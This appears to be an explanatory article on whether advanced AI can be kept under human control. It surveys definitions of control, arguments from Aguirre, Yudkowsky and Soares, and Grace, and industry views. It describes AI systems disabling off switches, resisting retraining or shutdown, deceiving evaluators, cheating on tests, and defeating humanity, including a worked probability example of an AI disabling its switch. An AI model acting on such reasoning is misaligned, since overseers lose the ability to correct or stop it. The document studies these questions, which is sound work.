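# Can advanced AI be built and kept under human control?

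## What it means to control an advanced AI

Controlling an advanced AI means being able to direct it, correct it and switch it off, even if it is more capable than the people who built it. People clearly control chess programs, which can beat any human player but can do nothing else. It is less clear whether they could control systems that handle almost any intellectual work, make their own plans and carry them out with little supervision. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that humanity is on course to build such systems and would have no way to control them. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (2026), a chapter for readers in NATO countries, that people can keep control.

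Some of this disagreement is about forecasts, such as how fast AI will improve, and some is about what "control" means. Someone who takes it to mean a working off switch and someone who takes it to mean that things turn out as people want can look at the same system and give opposite answers.

### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks, from bookkeeping to contract law. The term is loose, as ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes, and some writers use it only for much more capable systems. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. That definition is close to *superintelligence*, which is AI that far exceeds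 the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work, including mathematics, surgery and military planning.

An *agent* is an AI that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, using tools and acting in the world. For example, a system that books a trip to Rome, notices a cancellation and rebooks is an agent, but a chatbot that only lists flights is not. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes a stronger version that works on its own on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, and asks for clarification when it needs to.

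*Control* is people's ability to set an AI's goals, limit and correct what it does, and shut it down, whether or not it agrees. A warehouse manager has control of the robots if she can cap their speed, redirect them and cut their power. *Alignment* means that the AI itself has the goals its developers or users intend, so it would do what they want without being forced. A tutoring system is misaligned if it aims to keep pupils on the screen rather than to help them learn. *Oversight* means that people or other AI systems check what an AI does, either as it acts or afterwards. For example, an accountant might review a sample of last week's automatic payments.

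*Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people. When asked to drop a half-finished project, a corrigible assistant does so rather than talking its user out of the request. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) requires a corrigible agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The condition on influence is needed because an AI could otherwise persuade people to give only the orders it wanted, then pass any simple test of obedience by following them.

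### Alignment without control, and control without alignment

Writers often treat alignment and control as one thing, and Aguirre complains of it. They come apart in both directions.

An AI that managed a hospital's drug supply just as the hospital wished, but ignored every instruction to stop, would be aligned but not controlled. Patients would do well as long as the AI's goals stayed good and the hospital's wishes stayed the same. If either changed, the staff would have no remedy. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows for a milder case, in which people voluntarily hand power to AIs that are then neither rogue nor under human control. He doesn't call this a loss of control, but he accepts that such handovers can play a key role in causing one.

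A coding agent that pursues only high test scores, and would cheat to get them, is misaligned. It is still under control if its operators confine it to one machine, check all its work and can stop it at any moment, and it may be quite useful. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines control with such cases in mind. It distinguishes comprehension (knowing how a system works and what it will do) from instruction (telling it what to do), and reserves the word "control" for keeping or regaining hold of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. Shutting the system down is the simplest means of control, since it overrides every other instruction.

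The coding agent is the safer choice as long as it cannot overcome its restraints. A superintelligent system might be able to overcome them, which is why many researchers want alignment as well.

### Three accounts of control

Aguirre's definition is a strict one. In *Control Inversion* a system counts as under meaningful human control only if it has five properties:

- comprehensibility: people can understand what it is doing and why;
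- goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve;
- behavioural boundaries: they can rule some actions out;
- decision override: they can reverse a particular choice;
- emergency shutdown: they can turn the whole thing off.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), argues that when a system acts autonomously, its makers should guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee here means a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number, as is already the practice in other safety-critical fields. By this standard, the claim that a person can always switch a system off counts for little without an estimate of how often the switch would fail.

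It is debatable whether comprehensibility belongs on the list, since riders control horses without knowing what goes on in a horse's head. An opaque AI that people can reliably shut off is under control by the ARCHES definition but not by Aguirre's. So the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence may mean that nobody could follow its reasoning, which is fairly weak, or that nobody could stop it, which is very strong. Aguirre makes both claims, and bases the strong one on the system's speed, its strategic ability and the competitive pressures on its makers.

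*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. The goals must be plausibly attainable, but not certain to be met anyway. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, or a lottery they play fairly, because winning depends on luck.

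An office thermostat, one of their examples, illustrates the four conditions that follow. Somebody wants the building kept within two degrees of 20°C.

1. That person must be able to set the target and later reset it.
2. There must be a working control loop, which senses the temperature, decides what to do, intervenes and then senses again.
3. The heating must be strong enough for the coldest day. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, a term they take from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: a system needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it.
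4. The goals of the parts must fit together. If an energy-saving program shuts the boiler at four every afternoon, the office will be cold however good the thermostat is.

On this account, control is a matter of degree, and it is always relative to someone and to some level of goal. A company may have control when its customers do not. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that receive so much AI-generated fake evidence that judges can no longer do their job, even though no AI has taken over that job. And people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

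The definition's drawback is its breadth. As Chin and colleagues say, losses of control in this sense have existed for a long time. Many look like ordinary bad management. The definition does little to distinguish an AI that resists being shut down from a cold office, though these are different kinds of problems.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) worry in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that laws and standards demand "human oversight" without defining it. They distinguish control from oversight by when each method works and who applies it. Control is operational, acts before or during deployment, and prevents failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives against future ones. For example, a hard limit in a fuel-injection pump's software is control, while appeals to a human against automated decisions,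 liability for harm and near-miss reporting are oversight. Some oversight aims at prevention, such as an alarm that flags odd behaviour, but somebody must be able to act on the alarm, which requires control.

Manheim and Homewood take from control theory the result that limits fixed in advance require a known system and sufficient feedback. A general-purpose agent in changing surroundings meets neither condition, so control depends on human judgement in real time, which easily becomes routine approval of decisions the machine has already made. Oversight requires someone who understands the system well enough to notice a failure. Manheim and Homewood find it far from clear that anyone can ever make control of the most advanced AI robust.

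### A power grid that nobody else can run

These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same AI. Suppose an AI has run a country's power grid for ten years, and blackouts are rarer and bills are lower. The utility has let its control-room engineers go and rebuilt the network so that it depends on adjustments too fast for any person to make. The AI is aligned and corrigible, so it would stop if ordered to. But the country would then lose power for months, because nobody else can run the grid.

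Aguirre's list is hard to apply to this case. The utility can change the AI's goals, for example from low prices to larger reserves, and can forbid it to exceed certain voltages. A person can override the AI's decisions in principle, but this is hard to do without enough time to judge them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight becomes difficult when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale. The off switch also works, but no responsible minister would use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this situation, in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The list does not specify whether "can shut it down" means physically able to, or able to without unacceptable consequences, so it is unclear whether the utility meets the fifth requirement.

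On Chin and colleagues' account, the country still controls whether the lights stay on, since it sets that goal and reliably achieves it. But it has lost control over how the grid runs, because it can no longer choose to run it some other way. It does not meet the condition of requisite variety, because without the AI, the remaining people and equipment cannot cope with a storm or a failed power station.

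Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight shows a different defect. The voltage limits are real control and the regulator's yearly audit is real oversight, but an auditor who found a serious flaw could recommend almost nothing, because withdrawing the system would be too disruptive.

The country in this story gave up its alternatives through a series of sensible cost cuts, without any hostile machine being involved. It could have kept those alternatives by paying for spare engineers and regular drills. Their loss falls outside a definition of control based only on the AI, and it would not have shown up under one based only on outcomes, because the outcomes were excellent for ten years.

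### From Turing to Bostrom

The worry that humans could lose control of AI is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans, and in 1960 Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them, as ABC News recounts. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of how feedback steers machines and living things towards a goal, and much of the engineering theory of control comes from it.

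The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its modern form, "the control problem", in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) tabulates the remedies he listed, which fall into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Its makers can confine it physically, restrict its flow of information, run it on inferior hardware, make it depend on a reward, or shut it down when it shows signs of danger. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals, for example by teaching it to stay within modest bounds, or by adding AI to a system that is already benign, such as a human brain.

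That is the distinction between control and alignment in older terms. The distinction later blurred again. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) has "the problem of control" in its subtitle but argues that the central challenge is to align machines' objectives with human values.

### How experts divide

Field's survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Of those who replied, 35% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. About half (51%) expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. People who trusted the off switch also tended to see AI as a tool and to think catastrophic risks are overstated,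 and Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposing view, AI as an uncontrollable agent, was more common among safety researchers, whose average agreement that we can always turn AIs off was 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for academics.

Respondents who worried least also knew least about the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to survive, gain resources and avoid being changed. Field reports in the abstract that 21% had heard of it, which does not match the survey's table. Field infers that better explanation would help. Perhaps it would, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The sample is also limited. One in ten people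 replied, and about ten at most were safety researchers, many of them from a fellowship Field belonged to. The two views are best read as tendencies, since some of the correlations behind them are as low as 0.25.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, examines reasoning, whereas Field looked at opinions. The study draws on what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI risk in 493 episodes between 2018 and 2026. Two language models broke each argument into premises, and a third reconciled their versions. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and looked for points where the two could not both be right.

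On existential risk, 82% of 9,182 such pairs contradicted each other. Claims about cause and effect made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if all the others were settled. Forecasts made up 11% of premises and 26% of root disagreements, while claims about current facts made up 39% of premises and 19% of root disagreements. Values accounted for 11% of root disagreements.

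Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that AI will improve gradually, that countermeasures have followed every past technology, and that many good AI systems will hold off the bad ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more while the system rewrites itself. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety work to keep pace and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

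Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and they may reason differently off the air. The method is also weakest on values, because speakers most often left them unstated and the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues respond that an earlier project, in which opposing experts held discussions for months, reached the same result. If they are right, evidence could in principle narrow much of the dispute.

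However, experts who agree that superintelligence will arrive soon can still disagree about whether people could control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published statements and describes two camps that both expect superintelligence soon. One camp thinks its builders could keep it under control, and predicts that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. The other thinks they could not, and predicts human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

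Four answers to that question have serious defenders. Aguirre and Yampolskiy argue that people could not keep control of a superintelligence, at least on anything like the present course. LeCun and many engineers think developers can build control step by step, correcting each generation of systems before building the next. Advocates of the *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, think people can keep control by never building a machine that acts. Others expect society to control AI as it controls other technologies, through laws, markets, institutions and ordinary engineering.

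## The view that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Some researchers expect that people would lose control of a superintelligence soon after building it, and that everyone would probably die as a result. The best-known of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *The Problem* gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present methods and understanding. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

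That claim is about present methods, and it leaves open that better ones might work. Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that less intelligent agents can never permanently control more intelligent ones. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* falls between the two. It concedes that superintelligence might be controllable if systems came with mathematical proofs of their behaviour and gained capability gradually, but says this approach would require reversing nearly all of the industry's priorities.

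Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses a version of the argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Most of the dispute about control concerns the second premise. The usual case for it has four steps: (1) training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend; (2) most goals give an AI reasons to resist correction; (3) an AI that resists, and is much more capable than people, will win; and (4) people may not get another try.

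### Training does not reliably produce the intended goals

Developers train a modern AI rather than writing goals into it. The AI is a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. The score depends only on behaviour. An assistant that cares about its users and one that cares about high ratings will both give helpful, polite answers as long as such answers earn high ratings, so they will score the same. The difference will show only when a lie would please a user more than the truth.

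Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, and one result was a taste for sweet food, which at that time provided energy. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Someone who knew what evolution selected for, but had never met a human, would have been unlikely to predict this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's eventual preferences to be related to its training just as indirectly.

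An AI can learn what people value just as it learns other facts, but Aguirre says that nobody has a method, even in theory, for making it care about those values. He compares such an AI to a high-functioning psychopath, who knows how to behave and does so when it is advantageous. He adds that companies come to understand flight better by designing better aeroplanes, but can make a more capable AI without understanding it any better than the last one.

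Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes this step in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She lists three reasons people give for expecting superhuman AI to be goal-directed: such systems are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and an agent with inconsistent preferences may tend to become more consistent. But she points out that "goal-directed" is a vague term. A system can act purposefully in many situations without trying to steer the whole world towards one outcome, and most people act this way. She also argues that an AI's values might differ only slightly from human ones. Image generators, for example, learned to draw convincing human faces without anyone specifying what a face should look like, even though people are very sensitive to errors in faces.

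In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that the objections disappear if the argument is stated slightly differently. The example of faces is indeed weak, because it shows that an AI can learn a subtle human standard, which Aguirre grants, but does not show whether the AI would keep to that standard when something else suited it better.

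Her point about goal-directedness is harder to dismiss. Customers will pay for an agent that can run a project for weeks and work around obstacles, so developers have good reason to build one. But customers do not usually want the project finished by any means necessary. The argument that AI would cause extinction depends on an AI much more single-minded than a good project manager, and it is unclear whether training for long tasks produces one.

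### Most goals give reasons to resist correction

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. It would also try to copy itself and acquire resources. Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and named it instrumental convergence. He listed five things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: surviving, keeping its present goals, thinking better, improving its technology and gaining resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind.

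Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of finishing its task if nobody interferes, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will stop it first. Its chance of finishing is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If it could disable the off switch, its chance would rise to 88%, even if the effort took two percentage points off the original 90%. An AI that cared only about finishing would therefore disable the switch, whether its task was curing a disease or counting grains of sand. It would also try to stop its operators from replacing its goal, because with a new goal it would no longer work towards the old one.

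An AI that valued stopping on request as highly as finishing its task would have no reason to resist being stopped. But developers do not know how to instil that value reliably.

Aguirre finds the same pattern in companies. A firm whose only goal is profit may come to seek political influence, keep secrets and undermine research showing that its products are harmful. He also points out that in tests, some current AI systems have deceived their evaluators and tried to avoid shutdown.

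The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). An agent will not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. More money would help with most people's plans, yet few people rob banks, because robbery is risky and they have easier ways to get what they want. Gallow considered an agent with randomly chosen desires and found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and keep more options open for later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival or gaining resources, and concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

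One reply is that nobody will build an AI with random desires. Developers want AI for large, long projects, in which extra resources and freedom from interruption help. The particular tendencies Gallow found also matter, because an agent that protects its present desires has a reason to resist retraining, even if it has no interest in money or computers. His result therefore counts more against the claim that an AI would seek power than against the narrower claim that it would resist correction.

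### A much more capable opponent wins

If an AI has reasons to resist control, keeping control of it is a contest. *Control Inversion* argues that people would lose that contest whatever restraints they started with, because the AI would be faster, more capable and better at strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to chess, where people can predict that a modern program will beat the world champion even though they can't predict its moves. They think people can likewise be confident that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, even if they don't know how it would do so.

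*Precedents for the unprecedented* draws on history, including Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca, to argue that a more capable newcomer rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself and that the earlier inhabitants cannot undo the changes. In 1532 Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. The example is less clear than it looks, because disease and civil war had already weakened the empire and Pizarro soon had many local allies, although a superintelligence might find allies too.

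Chess is a questionable model for a conflict between people and a superintelligence because both players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board. A chess program that began with only a king and a few pawns would lose to a decent amateur. People, by contrast, would start with control of the factories, the armies and the AI's own power supply.

How much power intelligence brings is also disputed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* attributes human dominance to a fairly small improvement over the brains of other apes. *Superintelligence 8*, written for an online reading group on the book, quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that much larger improvements earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to people as people stand to mice. Davis asks whether the better comparison might be an elephant and a mouse, since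 the elephant has a far larger brain but does not rule over mice.

Grace argues along similar lines that humans owe much of their power to tools, institutions and knowledge built up over generations, so a single brilliant mind might achieve less than the comparison with apes suggests. Grace also argues that an AI would face people with powerful AI tools of their own, and that the argument seems to apply equally to large companies, which are more capable than any individual and have goals that differ somewhat from society's. Yet companies have not wiped people out in the pursuit of profit on the scale one would expect if the argument were right.

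Companies, however, consist of people, work at human speed and depend on their employees' cooperation, whereas an AI could run thousands of copies of itself that all pursue the same goal. The elephant comparison is also imperfect, because elephants are no better than mice at engineering or military planning, while a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at both. The objection about chess pieces is stronger, but it holds only as long as people keep their advantage. The utility that let an AI run its power grid and dismissed its engineers had given up part of that advantage.

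Even if AI systems became very powerful, people would not necessarily become powerless. The philosopher Adam Bales asks what else must be true for the first to lead to the second. Power here means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, and one party can gain it without another losing any. An AI that ran mines on the Moon would gain a great deal of power without leaving anyone on Earth with less. For people to lose power, the AI would have to compete with them for something or use its power to restrict them. It also matters who loses power, since a cruel dictator losing control of a country differs from its voters losing control.

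*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* questions whether AGI would use its power against people, drawing on evolutionary biology and game theory. In both fields, a stronger party often has reason to avoid a fight because even the winner suffers losses. This is somewhat reassuring if people could seriously damage a superintelligence, but it would have much less reason to hold back if it could defeat them with as few losses as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. It might also harm people without fighting them, for instance by taking land and energy that they need.

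### The first serious failure may be irreversible

Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers corrected the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence is more like a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs after launch. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, expands on the comparison in his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can only approximate the conditions in the Martian atmosphere before a spacecraft enters it. The Mars Polar Lander mission cost more than 100 million dollars, and the lander appears to have crashed in 1999 because its designers failed to anticipate something. They had precise science to work from, which AI developers lack.

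An AI too weak to overpower people is safe to test, but the results may not apply to a superintelligence that could overpower them. A system that has the wrong goals and understands its situation also has a reason to behave well until people can no longer correct it, so developers could not tell from good behaviour alone whether a system's goals were right.

Many critics doubt that the change will be so sudden. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably try to escape human control before they are capable enough to succeed. Their failed attempts would be alarming but survivable, and developers could learn from them.

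That reply depends on people acting on the warnings, and on their fixes still working in more capable systems. It also depends on the pace of progress, since a few months between the first clumsy attempt and a competent one might be too little time to learn much.

If someone gives each of the four steps a probability of 80%, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With 95% for each step, it is about 81%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that a person can find every step likely and still reject the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They also show why doubts about individual steps do little to defeat the case for caution. A 41% risk would fall on everyone, and no regulator would license an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

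### Why control might fail even over a well-meaning AI

The arguments so far assume an AI with the wrong goals. Aguirre's more original argument in *Control Inversion* applies even to a friendly superintelligence. In an interview, *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (Clearer Thinking, 2025), he compares people's position to that of children whose parents try hard to keep them safe but do not take orders from them. He expects this because a superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought.

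His main illustration is a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth the speed of her company, so a week for her is almost a year for her staff. All the staff are honest and want to do what she asks.

| What the executive does | Time for her | Time for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a message | 10 minutes | more than 8 hours |
| Attends a meeting | 1 hour | about 2 days |
| Sleeps | 8 hours | nearly 17 days |
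| Works for a week | 7 days | 50 weeks |
| Goes on holiday | 2 weeks | nearly 2 years |

Suppose the company used to make 1,000 important decisions a day, and the executive checked ten of them, or 1%. Now it makes 50,000 in one of her days, and she can still check only ten, or 0.02%. Every question the staff send her delays their work by hours or days, so they start to guess her answers, usually correctly. They ask for standing permission to handle routine matters, then for a broader definition of "routine". Someone has to condense a year of events into a briefing she can read over breakfast, and whoever does that largely decides what she will think about.

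Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, compares this to a company developing well-meaning ways to bypass its chief executive. Nobody disobeys an order. The executive could still give one, but by the time she heard about the results, the company would have changed so much that the order might no longer make sense. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI, finds the analogy quite persuasive.

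In the interview, Aguirre describes the same problem from the AI's side, using the example of a fast and willing AI that is asked to invent a fusion reactor. The AI has to determine whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but waiting for a human to answer would feel like days. It will probably choose for itself, and then make many more such choices. In his view, autonomy means acting without human input and control requires that input, so the two conflict whatever the AI's intentions.

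People might still be able to follow a faster mind if they had enough time. Aguirre expects that they could not follow a superintelligence even then, and he compares a person controlling one to a fern controlling General Motors. The fern would not be in charge even if the company's bylaws required it to "do what the fern wants". But people, unlike ferns, can say what they want and notice whether they have got it. A patient can judge a knee operation by whether she can walk, without understanding what the surgeon did. Chin and colleagues tie control to achieving one's goals rather than to directing other things. On their account, the slow executive may have kept a good deal of control, because she set the company a goal and the company met it.

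The better defence of Aguirre's view is that the company may have shaped that goal. If the company writes all her briefings and advises her on every decision, she may come to want whatever is easiest for the company to provide. Her goals would then barely be her own, even though nobody set out to manipulate her.

She could also hire auditors who work at the company's speed. For AI, this means using trustworthy AI systems to supervise more capable ones, then using those to supervise the next generation. Aguirre thinks this would fail, and he returns to the fern to explain why. The fern charms a six-year-old into looking after it, and she writes instructions for a seven-year-old, who writes some for an eight-year-old, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but the company will end up doing what the fern wants only as far as its managers and shareholders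 happen to care about ferns. The story partly assumes its conclusion, because nobody in the chain checks anyone else's work. Real institutions have used rules, audits and courts to pass on their founders' purposes for centuries, with some losses.

A simpler remedy is to make the company wait for her. Aguirre accepts that this would work. In the interview, he says that a system which must keep coming back to people for guidance runs at their speed. His proposals in *Keep the Future Human* include chips that limit how fast an AI can run, and licences that people must keep renewing for it to run at all. So his argument shows that people would have to give up most of a well-meaning superintelligence's speed to control it, not that controlling it is impossible. Giving up that speed would be expensive for a company whose rivals did not do the same.

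### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

People who accept these arguments mostly conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, at least for now. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, and suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Aguirre calls for governments to prohibit superintelligence and to cap the computation used to train and run AI. He would allow powerful AI as long as it did not combine high intelligence, broad generality and high autonomy. A protein-folding program has high intelligence and a self-driving car has high autonomy, but neither could take over a company. Enforcing such rules between countries is a separate difficulty.

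The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its varied signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Someone could sign the statement without fully agreeing with the book, for example if they think that control is possible but that nobody has yet shown how to achieve it.

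In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would limit the development of superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Its supporters include Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a sponsor from each party and would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems in an emergency. This second bill assumes that an off switch would work, but supporters of a ban doubt that it would work on a superintelligence.

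Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving. Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI. Wang found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly designs better AI without limits, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that lawmakers were quoting him in support of a ban within hours.

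Wang agrees with Aguirre about that extreme case, and that nobody has to bring it about. He criticised colleagues in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and he rejected any "handover" of society to AI. But he did not call for a prohibition. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* that Wang responded to people's alarm by pointing to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. Wang also cited a proposal by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that AI companies should use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself.

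This request for restraint comes from a company that expects to spend between 135 and 145 billion dollars in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. Giella reports that Zuckerberg had written in August that the best path was to deliver superintelligence to everyone. If Zuckerberg means the same thing by "superintelligence" as Wang did in his warning, Meta plans to distribute something that its own head of AI doubts people could control. But Zuckerberg may well mean something milder, such as a very capable assistant that still takes instructions. Wang also wrote in his post that the remaining obstacles are specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experiments, and no longer intelligence. Davis and Grace would expect those obstacles to account for much of the time between building a brilliant machine and building a powerful one.

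## The view that control can be built step by step

Many AI developers think the risk of losing control of AI depends mainly on how they build it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks good choices can make the risk very small, though never zero, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

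Building control step by step requires developers to learn from one system how to make the next one safe, so systems must improve in fairly small steps. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes how the company came to expect this. It used to think AGI would arrive in a single leap, and it treated early systems with a caution out of proportion to their power, at first withholding the language model GPT-2, for example. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore practices what it calls iterative deployment, releasing each system, studying how people use it and how it fails, and applying the lessons to the next.

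Google DeepMind's plan, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, relies on a similar assumption called approximate continuity. Under this assumption, general capability should not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This limits the size of each step but not how quickly the steps follow one another. Ten modest improvements in a year would satisfy the assumption, although developers would have only about five weeks to study each one. A single leap from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work would violate it, and Shah and colleagues think such a leap would very likely bring a major problem that nobody had foreseen.

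In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that AI which is intelligent, acts on its own and is hard to control could threaten humanity's existence. But he says people who think AI will inevitably seek power treat a vague argument about incentives as proof, and assume that AI will have one narrow goal, unlike the models that companies actually train. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these passages in a critical reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

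Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples would have the same reasons to take resources as one that wanted only paperclips. This is right for an AI that pursues its goals as far as it can, but Grace pointed out that an AI can act purposefully without going that far.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in this view. Fortune (2026) points out that much of Anthropic's safety work also makes its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses want. The company therefore has a reason both to do this work and to present it as sufficient.

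### Training a model towards stated principles

Amodei proposes four defences: train models to have a good character, learn to read their internal workings, monitor them in use and publish any problems, and coordinate across the industry, with laws where necessary.

For the first of these, Anthropic writes a "constitution" for its Claude models. The version published on 21 January 2026 has 84 pages and about 23,000 words, according to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*. The constitution consists mostly of principles and values rather than specific rules. For example, a principle against helping thieves covers both hotwiring a car and defeating an electronic lock, while a rule against helping people hotwire cars covers only the first.

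Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the usual way of training a model towards such a document in *An Alien Mind* (2026):

1. Developers write down how they want the model to behave.
2. The model attempts a large number of tasks.
3. Another AI usually scores each attempt by how well it fits the document.
4. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

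Pachocki says this can work very well on average but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered and on how the model extends what it learned to new ones. Developers can also train a model on text chosen to encourage good behaviour, so that it picks up a good character much as it picks up a writing style. But if they then train the model hard on very difficult tasks, it can learn to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to fit whatever achieves the goal.

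Both methods have the problem that training scores only behaviour, not the goals behind it. Supporters of the stepwise view mostly accept this, so they also want to examine the internal workings of AI systems.

### Reading a model's internal workings

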